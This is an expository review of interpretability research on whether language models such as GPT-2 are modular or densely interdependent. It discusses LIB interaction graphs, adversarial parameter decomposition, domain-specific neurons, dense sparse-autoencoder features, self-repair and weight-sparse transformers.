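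### The neurons missing from the LIB graph

The LIB graph of GPT-2 had no nodes at the hidden neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues placed nodes at six points in each block: before, halfway through and after each of the two layer normalisations. An edge across the MLP runs from a direction j before the MLP to a direction i after it, so it combines the paths through all 3,072 hidden neurons:

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = Σₙ bᵢₙ · σ′(hₙ) · aₙⱼ

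Here aₙⱼ is the weight with which neuron n reads direction j, bᵢₙ is the weight with which it writes to direction i, and σ′(hₙ) is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's preactivation hₙ. Because the slopes change from one input to the next, the edge is zero on every input only if every term is zero or the terms cancel no matter which neurons are active.

No rotation can give each of the 3,072 neurons its own coordinate axis, because they read from a space with only 768 dimensions. The neurons are an ordinary basis for the hidden layer, but their reading directions are an overcomplete set in the layer before it. The sparse neuron circuits are therefore consistent with the idea that LIB failed because an ordinary basis has too few directions. They suggest that some of the missing directions are already in the weights and can be found without a sparse autoencoder.

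In the earlier example of three circuits in a plane, each circuit is a single ReLU neuron. If we stack two such layers and use the neurons as nodes, the active neuron in the first layer activates only its counterpart in the second. The graph then has three separate edges, whereas a rotated basis needs all four possible edges.

Adding the hidden layer to LIB would not be enough, because LIB would rotate that layer. Suppose two ReLU neurons have inputs h₁ and h₂, and each output depends only on its own input. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. When only the first neuron is on, the rotated output along u is h₁/√2 = (u − v)/2, which depends on both coordinates, so the rotation has created interactions that the neuron basis does not have.

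Leaving out the MLP's hidden neurons cannot fully explain GPT-2's density, because attention has no such neurons and its edges were dense too. The graphs for modular addition also left out the MLP's 512 hidden neurons, but in one of these networks 82 edges across the MLP were enough. Leaving out the neurons probably does the most harm when different inputs use different neurons for unrelated purposes, which is more likely in a language model.

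A direct test would be to repeat the edge ablations on GPT-2 with the unrotated hidden neurons as nodes. Comparing percentages of edges would be misleading, because the number of possible edges rises from 589,824 to about 4.7 million. If each neuron needed ten incoming and ten outgoing edges, the total would be about 61,000, within LIB's range of 29,000 to 118,000. The graph would be no smaller, but it would be easier to trace because each neuron would have only 20 edges.

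### Splitting the weights into parts

Neurons are fixed parts that may not match the network's computations, and attention has no equivalent of them. Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun, who had both worked on LIB, later turned from activations to the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which splits each weight matrix W into a sum of *subcomponents*:

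W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that measures the incoming activations along a single direction v_c and writes the result along a single direction u_c. The sum of subcomponents can have more terms than W has rows or columns, so in principle it can separate circuits in superposition. A remainder term accounts for any difference between the sum and W.

A separate network predicts each subcomponent's *causal importance*, g, at each position in a text. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it can do without it. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by

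m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can have any strength from zero to full, and the model's output should still stay the same. The team chose some values of r at random and others by an adversarial search for the combination that does the most damage. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage subcomponents that the model needs very often.

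Removing all the unneeded subcomponents together would be a weaker test than allowing any combination of them to be removed. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both should count as needed in VPD. Allowing any combination also makes it hard to build a lookup table with a separate part for every text, because the parts for other texts would interfere when the search switched them on. Consistent with this, the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the team varied the number available by a factor of eight, while the number of live transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

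The main experiment used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which the team had trained on part of The Pile. Its 24 matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to and from activations, had 38,912 subcomponents available. Of these, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, the model needed 205 (2.1%) of the live subcomponents at each position, or between eight and nine per matrix.

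Each matrix either reads from or writes to the *residual stream*, the list of 768 numbers that passes from layer to layer. Together, the live subcomponents of all the matrices use almost 10,000 directions in that space, and those in the first layer alone use 3,709. This is far more than an ordinary basis could separate, which suggests a need for an overcomplete basis, even though an average matrix has only about 415 live subcomponents, fewer than 768.

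The subcomponents in attention also span multiple heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention. Heads may therefore be the wrong units to use when looking for modules, just as single neurons can be.

### How much of the model does the decomposition explain?

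The 2.1% figure comes with a substantial loss of performance:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far into its training the original model was when it had the same loss. Keeping only the needed subcomponents gives the loss the original model had after 12% of its training.

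This loss is 0.23 higher than the original, more than twice the rise of 0.1 that the LIB tests allowed. But VPD removed parts from all 24 matrices at once, whereas the LIB tests pruned one pair of layers at a time. VPD's figure also counts parts, while LIB's counts edges. The 2.1% therefore doesn't show that VPD's interactions are sparser than LIB's.

The adversarial search, which looks for a harmful combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents, shows a more serious weakness. The team measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the altered model makes the same predictions as the original. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had collapsed.

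Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because the search can add up tiny amounts of interference from inactive circuits. They leave open how much robustness is enough, but think a better decomposition could be substantially more robust. They also found that VPD lost less performance than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives matched.

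### Do the subcomponents interact in blocks?

An appendix to the paper contains the closest thing to a search for modules. For the first matrix of each MLP, the team measured how strongly pairs of subcomponents meet at the same hidden neurons:

I(c, c′) = (Σᵢ |uᵢc| |uᵢc′| / Σᵢ uᵢc²) × (Σₓ |zc(x)| |zc′(x)| / Σₓ zc(x)²)

Here uᵢc is the weight with which subcomponent c writes to neuron i, and zc(x) is its activation at position x times its causal importance there. (The printed formula uses c's importance for both subcomponents, which appears to be a misprint.) The left factor measures whether the two subcomponents write to the same neurons, and the right factor measures whether both are active and causally important at the same positions. A subcomponent's interaction with itself is always 1.

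Suppose that c and c′ write equally strongly to the same neurons. The model needs c at 100 positions and c′ at only 10 of these, and each has an activation of 1 wherever the model needs it. Then I(c, c′) is 0.1 and I(c′, c) is 1, because the model needs c at every position where it needs c′, but needs c′ at only a tenth of the positions where it needs c.

In the first layer, most entries are much smaller than 1. When the team sorted the subcomponents by cluster, many of the large entries fell into blocks along the diagonal, which means the subcomponents interact mainly within their clusters. Others formed vertical and horizontal stripes, which come from a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer had particularly many interactions, and the team suspects its decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological".

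Separate modules would produce such blocks, but so could the way the team sorted the matrix. The clustering algorithm groups subcomponents that tend to be needed at the same positions, and the right factor of I measures nearly the same thing. The left factor may do little to correct this, because it uses absolute values, which prevent unrelated weights from canceling. For two subcomponents with random, normally distributed weights of equal size, the left factor is already about 2/π, or 0.64. Blocks could therefore appear even if the weights had no modular structure. Shuffling each subcomponent's weights among the neurons and recomputing the matrix would show how much of the pattern depends on the weights.

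The team calls the investigation very preliminary and the measure crude. They did not carefully tune the clustering. It also leaves out connections between positions in a text, so it is likely to miss a circuit in which a key at one word works with a query at another. The team rarely used the clusters in the rest of the paper because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

The matrices also cover only one layer at a time. Another appendix defines graphs that run through the whole model, with each edge equal to a derivative times the activation and causal importance of the earlier subcomponent. The team used these graphs to study single prompts, for example how the model chooses between "his" and "her" or closes a bracket. It also defined a version that sums the edges over the whole dataset, but reported no modularity score for it. It would be natural to repeat the LIB search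 on this summed graph, with shuffled edges as a control.

### What sparse use says about modules

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. A module in an interaction graph also requires that the same parts keep working together.

A network can use few of its parts at a time without having modules. Consider two networks that each have 10,000 parts and use 200 of them (2%) on any input. The first has 50 fixed groups of 200 parts and uses one group at a time, so each part only works with the 199 others in its group. These groups are modules. The second uses a different random selection of 200 parts each time. Any two of its parts are used together on about one input in 2,500, and no grouping is better than another, so it has no modules.

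VPD's ablation test does provide evidence about interactions on a single input. If the unneeded subcomponents can take any strength without changing the output, they cannot have much influence on the subcomponents that produce it. A fully robust decomposition would therefore show about 200 subcomponents working almost independently of the other 9,800 at each position, even if the selection changed from word to word. The collapse after 160 steps shows that the present decomposition is not fully robust, since the supposedly unneeded subcomponents can still ruin the model's predictions when they act together.

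## Could small language models be densely interdependent after all?

A network needs fewer neurons if its tasks share intermediate results. Suppose ten tasks each need 100 neurons of their own, plus the same 200-neuron preliminary step, such as working out which word is the subject. Ten separate modules would need 3,000 neurons, because each would have its own copy of that step, while a network that computes it once would need only 1,200. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons for everything it has learned from the web, so sharing would help it a lot. Ordinary training doesn't penalise connections between different parts of a network, and any connection that lowers the loss even slightly is likely to survive. On this reading, the LIB graph was dense because GPT-2 is dense, and a good method should have found a dense graph.

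This is compatible with the theory behind LIB, in which training favours solutions with few effective parameters. Ten copies of a step use more of these parameters than one copy does, so the same pressure could favour both separating modules and sharing results between them. Sharing would make the graph dense only if most intermediate results were each used in many places, because one module could pass a single result to ten others through a handful of edges.

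If low modularity comes from the measurement, better coordinates or a better score should reveal sparse connections or modules. If GPT-2 is densely interdependent, the density should persist in every basis and in every overcomplete set of features up to some size limit. The limit is necessary because a large enough set of features turns any network into a sparse lookup table. Damaging the parts used for one task should also harm unrelated tasks, and a network forced to use few connections should lose capability even if it keeps the same number of weights.

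Some of the evidence on features fits the first prediction. Turner and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer stayed dense after they switched to overcomplete features and removed the weakest weights. But Farnik and colleagues found sparser connections in trained networks than in random ones, so at least some of the sparsity is learned.

### GPT-2 compared with larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unrelated tasks use different neurons. It uses 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts,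 multiplied by the derivative of the model's preference for the right answer with respect to that neuron.

For each task, the team selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for either. Across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, this overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means two tasks shared roughly 23% of their top neurons if they came from the same domain and 6% if they didn't. Clustering the tasks by overlap recovered the four domains much better than clustering them by the similarity of their prompts.

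The team also set the top neurons for one task to misleading values while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. This counts against the prediction that damage spreads to unrelated tasks, at least in large models.

However, even tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as chance would produce, since two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%. The separation between domains also fades when the sets include less important neurons. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. In the one model where the team repeated the ablations at this threshold, accuracy fell by 43 points within domains and by nearly 17 between them.

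The scores also leave out much of what tasks might share. A neuron that helps the model read a minus sign has about the same activation for "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", so its score is close to zero. It could be essential to both arithmetic and physics without appearing in either set. The experiment therefore shows that the most specialised neurons differ between domains, but provides little evidence about how much processing the domains share.

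The pattern was weaker in GPT-2 small, where overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. The effect size, which is the difference in overlap divided by its spread, was 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in every large model. Han and colleagues describe the effect as an order of magnitude weaker, but by these figures it is about half that of the weakest large model. When they left out the language tasks, the effect size fell to 0.17 and was barely distinguishable from chance.

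Language was also the only domain where GPT-2 could do the tasks. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. In those domains it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts, which means it didn't distinguish between them. A model that can't reason about physics has no physics computation to separate from the rest, so low modularity may be partly due to models being weak. On this account, modules appear as a model acquires distinct abilities.

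This comparison is weaker than it looks. The team excluded tasks that the large models could not do but kept all 46 for GPT-2, so many of its scores come from tasks it was failing. At the same 0.1% threshold, GPT-2 would have only 37 neurons per task, and a 3% overlap between two such sets means about two shared neurons. Noise from such small sets lowers the effect size even if the underlying organisation is the same.

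The result does not show that GPT-2's computations are densely interdependent either. The LIB tests used ordinary web text, which GPT-2 predicts fairly well without solving physics problems. A more informative test would compare models of several sizes from one family, using only tasks that all of them can do and the same number of neurons per task. If modularity still rose with size, lack of space would explain the smaller models' low modularity better than lack of ability.

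### Features that are almost always active

Features that are active on most inputs are another possible source of density, since they can affect nearly everything. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find rarely active features, but they also find *dense features*, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these come from the model or from the autoencoder's training. They removed the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. The dense features therefore come mostly from the model's activations.

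Some dense features track position in a sentence or paragraph. Others follow the current topic, mark nouns and verbs, or favour next words that begin with a certain letter. One pair helps regulate how certain the model's prediction is. It makes sense for a model to keep such information available all the time. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

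GPT-2 small has dense features too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes two position features in the model's eighth layer, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, and a repetition feature active on about 20%. Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The 2024 paper conjectures that these pairs result from poor optimisation, whereas Sun and colleagues think the autoencoder uses two features to represent the positive and negative halves of a single line.

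A fairly small number of such directions could account for GPT-2's density. Suppose 20 directions in one layer affect everything in the next, and 20 directions in the next layer respond to everything in the first. With 768 directions per layer, this produces about 30,000 edges, or 5% of the possible total. With 80 such directions in each layer, the share is about 20%. Bushnaq and colleagues measured densities from about 5% to 20%. The four position directions they identified are too few to explain this, but a late layer of Gemma 2 2B appears to have about 100 dense features, judging by Sun and colleagues' figures for the letter features.

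A direction can be active often without affecting everything, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, GPT-2 could be dense and still contain modules, since the remaining directions might fall into groups without the hubs. The researchers could test this by removing the most connected directions from the LIB graph one at a time and checking whether modules appear sooner than in a shuffled graph.

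### Layers that compensate for one another

When researchers remove part of a language model, later parts often seem to make up for the loss. This *self-repair* looks like strong evidence of interdependence. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later parts were already opposing the removed part, and that the removal only ends that opposition rather than causing them to react to the damage.

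For example, suppose an early neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of what the early one adds. Removing the early neuron takes away 5, but the later neuron also stops subtracting 2, so the score falls by only 3. Someone who looks only at the later neuron sees its contribution rise from -2 to 0 and may conclude that it is compensating for the loss.

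To distinguish the two explanations, Ahmad and colleagues varied the early signal gradually while four models judged whether statements were true. They had found that just one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the effect on this task. A backup that switches on after damage should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. A permanent connection should instead follow a straight line:

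E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the later part's contribution to the answer, and λ is the strength of the early signal. λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. The constant "own" is the part's baseline contribution, and γ is the strength of the connection. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the early signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between.

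The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small, in the circuit that completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to". Of the ten heads the intervention could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. This supports the view that parts of GPT-2 influence one another even when nothing has gone wrong. But a permanent linear connection is an ordinary edge, and a few such edges do not make a dense graph. In the four larger models, the team had also picked directions whose weights favour words related to truth or falsity, so 68 of 81 does not estimate how common these connections are.

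Compensation also affects how to interpret edge ablations. If a later part normally cancels some of an earlier part's signal, ablating the edge that carries the signal does less damage than the signal's strength would suggest, so a strong edge can look dispensable. This would make a network look sparser than it is, so it can't explain away the density of the LIB graph.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between what successive layers add to the activations. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later, so the models learn it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.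 GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. By this measure, GPT-2's neighbouring layers depend on each other less than those of many stronger models, which doesn't fit the idea that weak models are especially interdependent.

### Other searches for modules

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), by Shilov, Fel and colleagues including Lucius Bushnaq, is the closest successor to the 2024 search. The team recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B for ten million prompts, and connected two neurons if they appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then ran the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions, using a score that compares each group's density with a fixed threshold instead of the chance term in Q. After forming the groups, they removed 17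 "always on" neurons, which were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

The search produced thousands of groups. One has six neurons in six layers and makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing these six neurons changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When the team instead kept the six neurons and four of the always-active ones, and removed all the other MLP neurons in those layers (about 86,000), the median divergence was only 0.053.

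Such groups explained only a small share of the model's behaviour. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer. For 3.3%, a group could account for twelve layers or more. Shilov and colleagues think the remaining prompts may involve computations that use many neurons, but their method may also have missed some groups. They considered only five neurons per layer for each prompt and discarded groups of more than 128, so they would have overlooked large modules. They also left out the last two layers, where influence seemed to be spread over more neurons even on single prompts.

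*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares circuits in five models for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, and five about its use, such as reasoning. Circuits for the two kinds of task had little in common, as one would expect if the models had a language module, but circuits for different formal tasks also had little in common. The two kinds of task separated only in tests of each circuit on other tasks, where formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. These results are evidence against all tasks sharing the same connections, but they don't show that the models have a single language module.

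A small network can also reuse its parts heavily in a way that follows the structure of its tasks. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a model with 58 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small, on ten operations such as copying a string or swapping its first and last symbols. The circuits for swapping, for repeating the string and for repeating its last symbol could also copy a string, and copying is a large part of all three operations. Circuits for related operations had many nodes in common, and the team could merge circuits to perform combined operations.

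Two further studies found specialisation but don't settle the question. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into groups that are strongly active on the same texts. Its method assigns every neuron to exactly one group and rewards groups of similar size, so it would also divide a network without modules. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen3 tend to combine information, while those in the outer layers tend to preserve it. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the heads that combine information reduced accuracy most. This is a division of labour between successive stages, each of which depends on the one before.

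### Forcing the connections to be sparse

The most direct test of the efficiency argument is to train a network with few connections and see what capability it loses. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

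They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it when all the others were fixed at their average activations. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Some of this difference may arise because they removed nodes but measured circuit size mainly by the number of edges. In a dense model, every weight between two remaining nodes counts as an edge, however small.

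However, with the total number of weights fixed, counting the zeros, models with fewer non-zero weights performed worse. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability. The dense reading predicts these drawbacks, but so does every other reading, because setting 99.9% of a model's weights to zero removes most of its capacity whether or not the original was modular.

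A more informative test fixes the number of non-zero weights and spreads them over a wider network. Each neuron then has fewer connections, so performance should get worse if the dense reading is right. Gao and colleagues found that performance improved and the circuits became smaller. A given number of weights apparently works better spread thinly over many neurons than densely connecting a few. This fits the superposition reading, in which a dense model is a compressed version of a much wider sparse one. Ordinary training would then produce dense connections because narrow, dense networks run much more efficiently.

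The results also give some support to the view that small language models are densely interdependent. On harder tasks, the networks still spread concepts over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than dense models do. Gao and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have been wide enough, or that a little superposition may be useful at any width.

Results from sparse models also don't automatically apply to ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models have individually describable roles, which is not true of dense models such as Pythia-70M. As a first step towards connecting the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's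 signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model shifted towards the other mark. The dense model evidently has a corresponding signal, but it may compute it in a much more tangled way.

### Domains, circuits and modules

These studies look for structure at three levels, and finding it at one level does not establish it at another.

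| Level | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units for a domain | Related tasks use the same neurons | Whether the groups also depend on each other |
| A circuit for one behaviour | A few parts are enough for the behaviour | What else those parts do |
| Modules in the whole network | More edge weight lies inside groups than chance predicts | Whether the groups match any recognisable task |

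A network can have domain groups without having modules. Suppose grammar and arithmetic use different neurons in every layer, but each arithmetic neuron also reads from all the grammar neurons before it, because the model has to parse a question before answering it. The graph could then have as many edges between the two groups as inside them. The large models that Han and colleagues tested could therefore be organised by domain and still appear dense when measured with LIB.

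Circuits can also exist without modules, even in extremely sparse networks. The quotation-mark circuit of Gao and colleagues has four main components with 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses only 9 of these, and the other 32 lead elsewhere. In the circuit that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, six components have 283 connections, and a simplified diagram of the circuit needs just four. A module should have most of its connections inside, so neither circuit is likely to be one.

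Finally, a network can have modules without domain groups or small circuits. For example, one half of a model could predict the next word from grammar and the other half from the topic, with no connection between them until the final layer adds up their predictions. Its interaction graph would have two perfect modules up to that point. But every task would use both halves, so comparing the neurons for grammar, arithmetic and physics tasks might show no separation, and a circuit for any one task could include most of the network. GPT-2's weak separation by domain therefore can't confirm that its interaction graph has no modules.
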